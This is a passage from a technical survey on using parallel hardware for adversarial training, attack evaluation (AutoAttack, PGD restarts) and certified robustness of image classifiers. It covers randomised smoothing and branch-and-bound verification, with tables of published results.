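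These results are only an analogy for the cycling on MNIST. The proofs assume a loss that is convex for one player and concave for the other, an assumption that neural networks do not satisfy. They also assume that both players' gradients are stale, whereas the trainer in the MNIST system always uses its current weights.

More training sometimes ended the cycling. Bhat and colleagues extended the run with s = 64 from 60,000 updates to 300,000. About halfway through, accuracy on fresh attacks suddenly rose to match accuracy on stale ones, and then stayed close to it. The team has no firm explanation for this. Running five times as many updates would also cancel most of the gain from the extra GPUs.

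### The limit of 32 updates in practice

The real eight-GPU run used older examples than the simulation suggested would work. The trainer saved its weights for the workers only once every 100 updates, so just before each save the workers were attacking a network about 100 updates out of date. Robust accuracy was still about 90%. A varying delay may do less harm than a constant one, perhaps because the fresher examples after each save interrupt the cycle. Bhat and colleagues did not test varying delays separately.

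Saving the weights more often would have required moving far more data. The network's roughly 3.3 million weights take up 13 megabytes at 32 bits each, while a batch of 128 MNIST images takes up 0.4 megabytes. If the trainer sent its weights to seven workers after every update, it would send about 90 megabytes for each 0.4-megabyte batch it received.

The figure of 32 comes from one small network with two convolutional layers, one random seed and a dataset of handwritten digits. It also counts updates, and how much an update changes a network depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the stage of training. AttackRider, which trains on mildly stale examples, provides some indirect evidence on CIFAR-10. In *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, packing about 22 of BulletTrain's batches into each attack call, with the TRADES loss, lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.82%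 to 47.27%. The oldest examples in those runs were only about 21 updates out of date. A delay with no visible effect on digits may therefore lower robust accuracy on photographs by a point or two.

### ConAdv: attacking the next batch during the update

Even single-step adversarial training needs two passes in sequence, however many processors are available. *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removed this limit with a method called ConAdv. While some processors update the weights with the current batch, others use the same weights to attack the next batch. The adversarial examples are ready when the next update begins, but they were computed with weights that are one update old.

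For an image x with label y in batch t, the attack uses the previous weights:

$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha\,\nabla_x L(\theta_{t-1},\, x,\, y)$$

The update then uses the current weights on both versions of each image, where E denotes an average over the batch:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta_t,\, x,\, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta_t,\, \hat{x},\, y)\big]\Big)$$

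The plus sign before η in Liu and colleagues' paper is evidently a mistake, since it would make the weight updates increase the loss. They use separate batch normalisation for unchanged and adversarial images, and train with the layerwise optimiser LARS.

They wanted to improve accuracy on unchanged images, which falls when batches are very large. Adversarial examples can act as data augmentation that helps the network generalise better. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs on TPUs and compared ConAdv with an otherwise similar method that waits for fresh adversarial examples. They also tried AutoAugment, which distorts the training images using automatically chosen rules. The table gives accuracy on unchanged test images.

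| Training method | Batch 32K | Batch 64K | Batch 96K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.6% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| Ordinary training with AutoAugment | 76.9% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| Adversarial training with fresh examples | 77.3% | 76.2% | 75.3% |
| ConAdv | 77.3% | 76.2% | 75.3% |
| ConAdv with AutoAugment | 78.3% | 77.3% | 76.2% |

At the largest batch size, ConAdv gained one percentage point over ordinary training. It matched the method with fresh examples at every batch size Liu and colleagues tried, from about 1,000 images upwards. A delay of one update is a harder test of staleness here than it may seem, because 90 epochs at a batch size of 96K contain only about 1,200 updates. One update is therefore a larger share of the run than 32 updates were in the 60,000-update runs on MNIST.

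The time saved depended on the number of processors. Overlapping does not reduce the total computation, so it works best when extra processors would otherwise be idle. With enough TPUs for a batch of about 2,000, throughput rose from 36.1 to 71.3 images per millisecond, close to the 75.7 of ordinary training. At a batch size of 32K, complete training runs took 1,191 seconds with fresh examples, 677 with ConAdv and 622 with ordinary training.

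At a batch size of 64K, the reported times were 592 seconds with fresh examples and 227 seconds with ConAdv, a speed-up of 2.6. Running two computations at once can make training at most twice as fast, so something else must have differed between these runs. ConAdv's time also fell to a third when the batch size doubled from 32K to 64K, which suggests a change in hardware or settings.

Liu and colleagues did not test any model under attack, so their results do not show how stale examples affect robustness. Half of the training loss comes from unchanged images, and accuracy on those images would not reveal the sudden loss of robustness that can occur in single-step training.

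They do give a theoretical bound on how far a delay of τ updates can shift the worst-case image x*:

$$\|x^*(\theta_t) - x^*(\theta_{t-\tau})\| \le \frac{L_{x\theta}}{\mu}\,\eta\,\tau M$$

Here M limits the size of the weight gradient, and L_{xθ} limits how quickly the input gradient changes as the weights change. The bound grows with the learning rate and the delay, like the swings in the one-weight example. It also assumes that the attack's objective is strongly concave with curvature μ, the same doubtful assumption as in the convergence theorem for DAT. The one-weight example violates this assumption because its loss, wδ, has no curvature in δ. As a result, a tiny change in w that crosses zero moves the worst attack from one end of its range to the other.

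ConAdv's short delay would help little with multi-step attacks. With ten attack steps, overlapping the attack with a single update only reduces the number of sequential passes from 11 to 10. A larger gain requires attacking several batches at once, which means training on older examples.

### Related methods and larger datasets

A single device can also combine an attack step with a weight update. In the "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues, one backward pass computes the gradients for both the image and the weights, and the program updates both. It repeats this m times on each batch, so each attack step is computed with weights one update older than the weights it helps train. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of updates constant, and training takes little longer than usual. *Fast AdvProp* also computes both gradients together, and it attacks only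 a small part of each batch. Like ConAdv, it trains on both unchanged and adversarial images.

More recent work has applied the overlap to sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that shifts the weights, rather than the input, in a harmful direction before each update. This method also needs two gradients in sequence. *Asynchronous Sharpness-Aware Minimization For Fast and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) computes them at the same time in two threads, using the gradient from the previous update for the shift. *SAMPa* (2024) estimates the next weights and computes a gradient at that estimate in advance, which halves the computing time. Adversarial training could similarly compute attacks against an estimate of the next weights instead of an old copy, although neither method was designed for attacks on inputs.

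Researchers have tested stale weight gradients on a much larger scale. *Staleness-aware Async-SGD for Distributed Deep Learning* (2015) introduced ways to adjust the learning rate for stale gradients and reported almost linear speed-up without loss of accuracy. *Gap Aware Mitigation of Gradient Staleness* (2019) used smaller steps for staler gradients and reached 72.18% accuracy on ImageNet with 128 simulated workers. Both results are for ordinary training. No comparable test appears to have measured robust accuracy for the queue of adversarial examples on ImageNet, or even on CIFAR-10, so it is unknown whether smaller steps would also prevent the cycling seen on MNIST.

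### MultiGrad: parallel gradients without stale examples

Another way to shorten the chain is to replace successive attack steps with gradients that don't depend on each other. MultiGrad, the single-step method of Golgooni and colleagues, does this by comparing the gradients at N random starting points. All the gradients use the current weights, so no example is stale. An update needs N + 1 passes in total but only two in sequence.

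The comparison is meant to prevent the sudden collapse of single-step training. On CIFAR-100, under a 50-step PGD attack, ordinary single-step training with a random start ended with 0% robust accuracy at one step size and 23.78% at a smaller one. MultiGrad with N = 3 reached 25.31%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, MultiGrad reached 43.66%, compared with 38.73% for ordinary single-step training.

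Adding GPUs to try more starting points would soon stop helping. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 48.18% with two starting points, 48.31% with four and 47.87% with five, differences small enough to be due to chance.

Two-step PGD is a strong alternative to MultiGrad. It took 33.8 minutes on one GPU and was more robust than MultiGrad with N = 3 on all three datasets: 48.43% against 47.85% on CIFAR-10, 26.72% against 25.31% on CIFAR-100, and 47.28% against 43.66% on SVHN. With three GPUs and no communication delays, MultiGrad could at best match the 22.5 minutes of ordinary single-step training, and would use 67.5 GPU-minutes. Two-step PGD could split each batch across the same three GPUs, and would need only a 1.5-fold speed-up to match that time.

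## Running attack evaluations in parallel

A trained model's weights are fixed, so each device can load a copy and attack its own share of the test images without waiting for the others. Batch normalisation does not make the devices depend on each other, because it normally uses stored averages at test time.

The devices communicate only at the end. If c_d images on device d survive every attack, the robust accuracy on N test images is

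$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{M} c_d$$

so each of the M devices has to send only one whole number.

Suppose an evaluation takes W hours on one GPU, and each GPU takes time s to start up and load the model. On M GPUs, the running time is s + W/M and the total is W + Ms GPU-hours. With W = 8 hours and s = one minute, 64 GPUs finish in 8.5 minutes and use 9.1 GPU-hours, about 13% more than one GPU. By comparison, the hypothetical training job from earlier, under Amdahl's law, used about four times as many GPU-hours on 64 GPUs as on one.

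Some data loaders repeat a few images so that every device gets the same number, which can easily cause a small counting error. With 10,000 images on 64 devices, each device gets 157, so 48 images are counted twice unless the program removes the repeats.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack because many researchers had tested their defences with badly tuned attacks. AutoAttack has no settings for the tester to choose. The table shows what each attack does to one image and how accurate a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues was under that attack. The network classified 87.14% of unchanged images correctly.

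| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run | Approximate cost in attack steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 1 | 100 steps | 100 | 44.75% |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | 9 | 100 steps | 900 | 44.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 9 | 100 steps | 900 | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 2,500 | 53.10% |
| All four | 20 | | 4,400 | 44.04% |

A query is only a forward pass, so it takes about half as many operations as an attack step. The estimate for FAB is probably too low, because Croce and Hein describe APGD as the fastest of the attacks.

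APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε and can halve it at checkpoints, which fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of a 100-step run. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point it has found. The checkpoints depend on the planned length of the run, so two devices running 50 steps each would not reproduce one run of 100.

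The first attack uses the ordinary classification loss, cross-entropy. The gradient of this loss can round to zero when a model is extremely confident, which stalls the attack. One CIFAR-10 defence kept an accuracy of 79.67% under this attack but only 41.16% under the second, which uses a different loss:

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

Here z_y is the model's output for the correct class, z_t is the output for a chosen wrong class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest outputs. Multiplying all outputs by the same constant leaves the loss unchanged, so making the outputs larger can't mask the gradient. The nine runs target the nine wrong classes with the highest outputs on the unchanged image.

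FAB searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random, without using gradients, and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components, and 48 had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models.

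### Splitting by images or by attacks

The AutoAttack software runs each attack only on the images that the previous attacks failed to break. This saves time without changing the result, because one successful attack is enough to count an image as broken.

Suppose a hypothetical model classifies 8,500 of 10,000 unchanged images correctly. The first attack leaves 5,000 of these correctly classified, the second leaves 4,700, and the last two cause no further errors. In this example, every run also continues to its full length.

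| Attack | Images received | Attack steps (millions) | Attack steps if run on all 8,500 images (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 8,500 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | 5,000 | 4.50 | 7.65 |
| FAB, targeted | 4,700 | 4.23 | 7.65 |
| Square Attack | 4,700 | 11.75 | 21.25 |
| Total | | 21.33 | 37.40 |

If four GPUs split the images evenly, each runs all four attacks on its own quarter, which preserves the saving in attack steps. Each GPU then performs about 5.3 million steps, so the evaluation finishes four times as fast as on one GPU.

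If each GPU instead runs a different attack on all 8,500 images, the total work rises by 75%. The evaluation can't finish until Square Attack does, and that takes 21.25 million attack steps, almost as many as a single GPU needs for the whole evaluation. Using four GPUs therefore saves almost no time. Square Attack can stop working on an image once the model misclassifies it, but if 6,000 images would survive the attack, it still needs at least 15 million steps, and the speed-up is at most 1.4.

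Running different attacks at the same time becomes useful when splitting the images across devices leaves some devices idle. For a single image, AutoAttack runs 1,900 attack steps and 5,000 queries in sequence, which takes 44 seconds at 10 milliseconds per step and 5 milliseconds per query. Running the nine target classes in parallel cuts this to 28 seconds, and running all four attacks at once cuts it to 25 seconds, the time Square Attack takes on its own.

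A tester can also combine the two approaches. In the example, the first two attacks find every image that can be broken, so running FAB and Square Attack at the same time on the 4,700 survivors repeats no work. The benefit depends on the defence. For the defence that kept 79.67% accuracy under the first attack, filtering would have saved almost nothing until the second attack had finished.

### Uneven shares and shrinking batches

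An image takes 100 attack steps if the first attack succeeds and about 4,400 if every attack fails. In the example, images that withstand every attack account for 97% of the work, so a device's running time depends mainly on how many of them it receives.

If the images are divided at random among a few devices, each device has a similar number of survivors, the images that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. With eight devices, the one with the most survivors would typically have about 4% more than average. With 64, each device starts with only about 156 images, and the one with the most survivors would have about 20% more than average. The split can be much more uneven if the test set is sorted by class and divided in order, because some classes are harder to defend than others. The devices can even out the work by dividing the survivors again after each attack, which only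 requires exchanging a list of image numbers.

Filtering also shrinks the GPU's batches. In the example, a batch of 128 images falls to about 109 for the first attack, 64 for the second and 60 for the last two. Sixty small images are too few to keep an RTX 4090 fully busy running ResNet-18, so filtering would save little time unless the program combines the remaining images from several batches into full ones. When too few images remain to fill a batch, the program can include each image nine times, once for each target class.

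### Restarts and random samples

Random restarts can fill a batch in the same way. The program copies each image R times, gives every copy a different random starting point, and attacks all the copies in one call. Restarts can also run on separate devices, but each device needs its own random seed, or they will all try the same starting points.

Running restarts side by side gives up the chance to stop early. If each restart breaks an image with probability p, then r restarts break it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^r. Running them one after another and stopping at the first success takes, on average,

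$$\frac{1 - (1-p)^r}{p}$$

restarts. For r = 10 and p = 0.5, that is about 2 instead of 10. For p = 0.001, it is 9.96, so stopping early saves almost nothing. A sensible compromise is to run one or two restarts on every image first and then run the rest in parallel on the survivors.

Some defences add randomness to the model, so the same image can give a different gradient each time. For these models, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at the same point before each APGD step:

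$$g = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y; r_i)$$

where r_i stands for the model's random choices in sample i. Square Attack likewise judges each change by its average effect over 20 forward passes. This version of AutoAttack leaves out FAB, because FAB's results lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo them. It also replaces the nine targeted APGD runs with one untargeted run and cuts Square Attack to 1,000 iterations.

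The two APGD runs then take 4,000 gradient computations per image, and Square Attack takes 20,000 forward passes. Together, these equal about 14,000 attack steps, over three times as many as in the standard version. But the 20 samples are independent, so with enough hardware the longest sequential chain is 200 attack steps and 1,000 queries, shorter than in the standard version. All the samples for an image should stay on one GPU if they fit, because splitting them requires the GPUs to exchange gradients at every step.

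### Batched libraries and cheaper attacks

All of these arrangements require software that attacks many images in one call. Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, added this feature in version 3, also called Foolbox Native. According to release notes on the package tracker PyUp, its developers rewrote every attack "with real batch support" and made the code run directly in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. Its PyPI page describes the new version only as "much faster" than versions 1 and 2.

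As a rough estimate based on the overhead throughput of an RTX 4090, attacking CIFAR-10 images in full batches instead of one at a time could be up to about 128 times as fast on ResNet-18 and 16 times as fast on WideResNet-34-10.

Making each attack step more effective also saves computation. In *A²*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that chooses the type and size of each step for each image. On four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, 20 steps of this attacker lowered robust accuracy by 0.04 to 0.15 percentage points more than 100 steps of PGD. However, the attacker needed 10 to 20 epochs of training on a new model before it became stable, which probably takes more computation than it saves in a single evaluation. Xu and colleagues designed it mainly for adversarial training.

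Their results also show that extra attack steps add little when a defence is sound. Raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 lowered robust accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.5 points. Croce and Hein describe a more extreme case, a model whose developers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Those 36,000 attack steps per image gave a robust accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 52.84% for AutoAttack.

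### One attack setting per processor core

In *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024) used parallel hardware to search for the best attack settings. They attacked kernel support vector machines, which classify a new example by comparing it with selected training examples using a similarity function called the kernel.

Their program lists every combination of step size, perturbation limit, number of steps and batch size. It runs a complete PGD attack for each combination on a separate processor core, using the same test data. Any remaining combinations wait until a core is free. The experiments ran on one machine with 128 cores and used artificial examples, records of network intrusions and data about social media users.

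The published ranges contain 640 combinations per model, or five for each of the 128 cores, but the runs differ greatly in length. A quarter of them, 160 runs, take 1,000 steps each and account for 90% of all the steps. These long runs need two rounds, with most cores free for shorter runs in the second. If running time is proportional to the number of steps, the whole search can be at most 89 times as fast as on one core. Dividing the test data as well as the settings would remove this limit. Meyers and colleagues timed each attack individually, so their times don't show how close the search came to the limit.

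The researchers found that an attack's running time had little to do with the damage it did. The correlation between running time and the model's error was 0.18, compared with 0.54 for step size and 0.34 for the perturbation limit. They concluded that choosing good settings is far more effective than adding processor time.

This conclusion applies only partly to deep networks. In a support vector machine with a linear kernel, the gradient points in the same direction everywhere, so one large step can be as good as a thousand small ones. The loss of a deep network can have many peaks, and more steps and restarts can then make the attack much stronger. The correlation was also low partly because some perturbation limits were so small that no number of steps could have made the attack succeed.

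The arrangement would also need to change for deep networks, which require a GPU with full batches rather than one core per attack. Running every setting on the same images repeats work on images that another setting has already broken. This repetition is justified for comparing settings but wasteful for measuring robust accuracy.

Meyers and colleagues also found that adversarial retraining made their models less accurate on unchanged data and still failed to protect them reliably. Their program adds finished adversarial examples to the training set and retrains the model, instead of attacking the current model before every update, so the result is weak evidence about adversarial training of deep networks. They argue that the higher running costs of neural networks make the defender's position even worse, but they did not test any. Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*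 (2025), describes later work in which cheap, low-precision hardware improved the robustness of neural networks without reducing accuracy. Such results need careful checking because low precision can weaken the attacks used for testing.

### How longer attacks overturned a published defence

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% robust accuracy on ImageNet using adversarial logit pairing, a penalty on the model's outputs, and called the result the state of the art. Their result shows how much a defence's reported robustness can depend on a weak test.

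Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the developers' released model with the same perturbation limit of 16 colour levels. They first ran the developers' evaluation code with the number of PGD steps raised from the default 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it stopped making progress. Robust accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its chosen wrong class for 98.6% of the images. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

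Plots of the loss around individual images suggest why the short attack failed. The loss was sometimes lower close to the original image and had more bumps than in an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps to get past them. The defence slowed the attack but did not make the model more robust.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model, but told Engstrom and colleagues that their own published figures came from other, unreleased models. The 27.9% and the 0.6% were therefore measured on different networks.

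A small group could easily have run the longer attack. Running 1,000 steps on each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take 50 million attack steps, about as many passes through the network as 39 epochs of ordinary training. Many GPUs could share this work.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested further models with many more restarts. One model used logit squeezing, a method from Kannan and colleagues that takes less compute and keeps the model's outputs small. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images.

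| Model | 40 small steps, 1 run | 200 larger steps, 1 run | 200 larger steps, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing without adversarial training | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |

Better settings for a single attack run removed almost half of the apparent robustness of logit squeezing, and restarts removed most of the rest. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a successful attack. The adversarially trained model lost much less of its apparent robustness.

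The last column represents up to 2 billion attack steps per model, since each image could need 2 million. Training the model with logit squeezing took only about 30 million passes, so testing it could require far more computation than training it. The test is also well suited to parallel hardware because no run is longer than 200 steps.

Mosbach and colleagues judged adversarial logit pairing more favourably than Engstrom and colleagues did. Pairing did about as well as adversarial training on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy of 10.7% compared with 7.3% for the best adversarially trained model without pairing. However, they could not tell whether this was real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss. The accuracy of a released Tiny ImageNet model fell from 31.8% to 3.6% under an attack with 400 steps and 100 restarts.

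### Attacks that more devices cannot supply

Extra devices let a tester run the same attack from more starting points, with more settings and on more images. This helps if the attack can succeed but rarely does. If a defence makes the gradient zero or misleading, every restart has the same problem, and thousands of restarts are little better than adding random noise to the image.

Croce and Hein tested one defence with a discontinuous output, which makes gradients unreliable. The FAB attack left its accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without an attack. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, lowered it to 20.44%. More computation helped once the attack suited the defence. Ten restarts of 10,000 queries lowered accuracy further, to 8.0% on 500 images.

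Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report a similar warning sign. Their CIFAR-10 model, which uses no adversarial training, starts each forward pass from a random internal state. Its robust accuracy was 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. With five restarts, raising PGD steps from 10 to 100 lowered robust accuracy from 79.80% to 76.10%. Adversarial examples computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered it further, to 70.59%, without using any information about the model under test.

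An attack with full access to a model should normally lower its accuracy more than one transferred from another network. Habibi and colleagues note that Square Attack lowered accuracy less than the gradient attacks did, which suggests that the gradients are still informative. But they accept that stronger attacks designed for the model may lower its accuracy further.

To design an attack for a specific defence, researchers find which part of the defence blocks existing attacks, then change the loss, the gradient estimate or the search method to get around it. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences. An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, no matter how many devices run it, while a certificate gives a lower bound.

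## Parallel computation for certified robustness

A model that withstands AutoAttack may still fail under an untried attack. A certificate rules this out with a proof that no change to an input within a stated radius alters the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have such a proof.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares certified accuracy with accuracy under attack for a small, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with changes of at most 2 colour levels. Of 200 test images, 50.0% withstood a 200-step PGD attack, and the team's verification program proved 44.0% robust. The program did not prove robustness for the other 6% that withstood the attack.

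Parallel hardware helps to different degrees with the two main ways of producing certificates. Randomised smoothing needs a large but fixed number of independent forward passes, whereas exact verification must work through a number of subproblems that is not known in advance and can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a smoothed version of a classifier instead of the classifier itself. Given any classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often when random noise is added to the image:

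$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\nu) = c\big), \qquad \nu \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Every colour value, on a scale of 0 to 1, receives its own normally distributed noise ν with standard deviation σ. Suppose f chooses the same class for a share of at least p of the noisy copies, where p is more than one half. Then g gives the same answer for every change to the image whose Euclidean length is below

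$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 if 90% of the copies agree and 0.58 if 99% agree.

The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with p. A change δ to the image shifts every noisy copy by δ. This shift moves the most copies out of the original class when the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to δ, and the share of copies in the original class then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). That share stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R.

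The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks of any size. This allowed Cohen and colleagues to certify classifiers for full-resolution ImageNet photographs, which they considered infeasible with any other certified defence in 2019. Their certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. These figures are not comparable with the usual AutoAttack results, because the radius limits the length of the whole change, while AutoAttack is usually run with a limit on the change to each colour value. For example, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels out of 255 produces a change of length 1.74.

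### Sampling 100,000 copies per image

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many fall into that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. Report the radius if the bound is above one half, and abstain otherwise.

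Each certificate therefore has a chance of up to 0.1% of being wrong.

The forward passes in randomized smoothing are well suited to parallel hardware because they need no gradients and none depends on the result of another. Several GPUs can divide the noisy copies of one image and add up their class counts at the end, or each can certify different images. GPUs that share an image need different random seeds, because repeated noise makes the sample look larger than it is and invalidates the stated confidence.

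Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image on one RTX 2080 Ti GPU, or about 42 hours for the whole test set. Each ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and they certified only 500. Certifying all 50,000 validation images would take about 64 days on one such GPU, or about a day on 64 GPUs.

Using the extra hardware to draw more samples per image brings little benefit. Even if all n copies agree, the program can conclude only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n), which limits the radius to

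$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(0.001^{1/n}\big)$$

The times in the table assume 15 seconds per 100,000 samples.

| Samples per image | Largest certifiable radius | Time per CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.15 seconds |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.5 seconds |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 15 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.5 minutes |
| 10,000,000 | 4.83σ | 25 minutes |

Increasing the number of noisy copies from 100,000 to a million takes ten times as much computation and raises the largest certifiable radius by 14%. The gain is even smaller when the copies disagree. If 90% of 100,000 copies fall into one class, the certified radius is about 1.265σ, and an unlimited number of copies would raise it only to 1.282σ.

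A larger σ raises the limit directly but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, accuracy on unchanged images fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

The smoothed classifier also needs many forward passes to make a prediction. With 100 noisy copies of each image, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

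### Training on 20 noisy copies

Smoothing works well only if the underlying network has learned to recognise noisy images. Smooth adversarial training therefore uses several noisy copies of each training image, and the batch grows with the number of copies. Zhang and colleagues used DAT, their method for large-batch training on several machines, to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 copies per image instead of 2. The table gives certified accuracy at different radii.

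| Noise and copies | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12, 2 copies | 83.2% | 80.4% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 65.4% | 54.5% | 0% |
| σ = 0.12, 20 copies | 83.8% | 81.2% | 78.4% | 74.8% | 66.1% | 55.0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.25, 2 copies | 75.2% | 73.0% | 70.8% | 67.8% | 62.5% | 56.2% | 49.8% |
| σ = 0.25, 20 copies | 76.4% | 74.8% | 71.6% | 68.8% | 63.2% | 56.6% | 51.4% |

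The largest gain was 2.2 percentage points, at a radius of 0.15 with σ = 0.12. Most other gains were about one point or less. The two zeros probably come from the sampling limit, because 100,000 samples with σ = 0.12 cannot certify a radius above 0.46, however good the network is.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distributed training makes large numbers of copies feasible. A single GPU could also train on 20 copies by processing a few at a time and adding up the gradients, though this would take longer. Training on 20 copies instead of two takes about ten times as much computation per epoch, and the comparison does not show what the two-copy method would achieve with the same computation.

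### Branch and bound

Given enough time, an exact verifier can determine whether any permitted change to an image would make the network misclassify it. Let m(x) be the network's output for the correct class minus its output for a particular wrong class. If the lowest value of m over all permitted versions of the image is above zero, no permitted change can produce that wrong class. To certify this, a verifier must prove that m is above zero for every permitted version, whereas an attack such as PGD searches for a version with a low value of m.

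The difficulty comes from the ReLU functions, which replace negative values with zero. A ReLU is unstable if the permitted changes can make its input z either positive or negative. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the verifier can enclose the ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Replacing every unstable ReLU in this way gives a lower bound on m that is easy to compute but may be too low. Take a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

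$$m(x) = 0.1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

The true minimum is 0.1, but the straight lines give a bound of −0.4 because they don't account for both ReLUs depending on the same x.

Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU and considers the inputs that make z positive separately from those that make it negative. The ReLU is linear in each subproblem, so the bounds improve. In the toy example, splitting on the sign of x raises both bounds to 0.1 and completes the proof. In general, the verifier discards the subproblems whose bound is above zero, splits the others again, and stops when none are left or when it finds an adversarial example.

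### Bounding many subproblems at once

Older verifiers computed each bound by linear programming, which finds the minimum of a linear function under linear constraints. The bounds are tight, but linear programming is slow and runs poorly on GPUs. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with bound propagation, which carries linear bounds back through the network layer by layer. This resembles a backward pass, so a GPU can process a batch of subproblems together. The method splits 200 or 400 subproblems per round, depending on the network, and improves the slopes α of the linear bounds by gradient ascent.

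Simple bound propagation ignores some of the conditions that splitting creates. It can spend time on a subproblem that requires one ReLU to be active and another inactive, although no input satisfies both. Xu and colleagues therefore still called a linear programming solver when the list of open subproblems reached 12,000.

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, includes these conditions in the bound. For a subproblem that requires z ≥ 0, it uses the inequality

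$$\min_{x \in C,\; z(x) \ge 0} m(x) \;\ge\; \max_{\beta \ge 0}\; \min_{x \in C}\,\big[m(x) - \beta\, z(x)\big]$$

where C is the set of permitted versions of the image. The extra term can only lower the value for inputs that meet the condition, so every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. The GPU can improve β for many subproblems at once and stop at any time without making the proof wrong. If no input meets the conditions, the bound can grow without limit, and the verifier can discard the subproblem.

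Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on three small CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 problems per network and a one-hour limit per problem. They took earlier verifiers' times from previous publications, so the hardware may differ. The table gives average times, with the share of unsolved problems in brackets.

| Verifier | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR (linear programming) | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
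| Xu and colleagues | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR's splitting rule | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, better splitting rule | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

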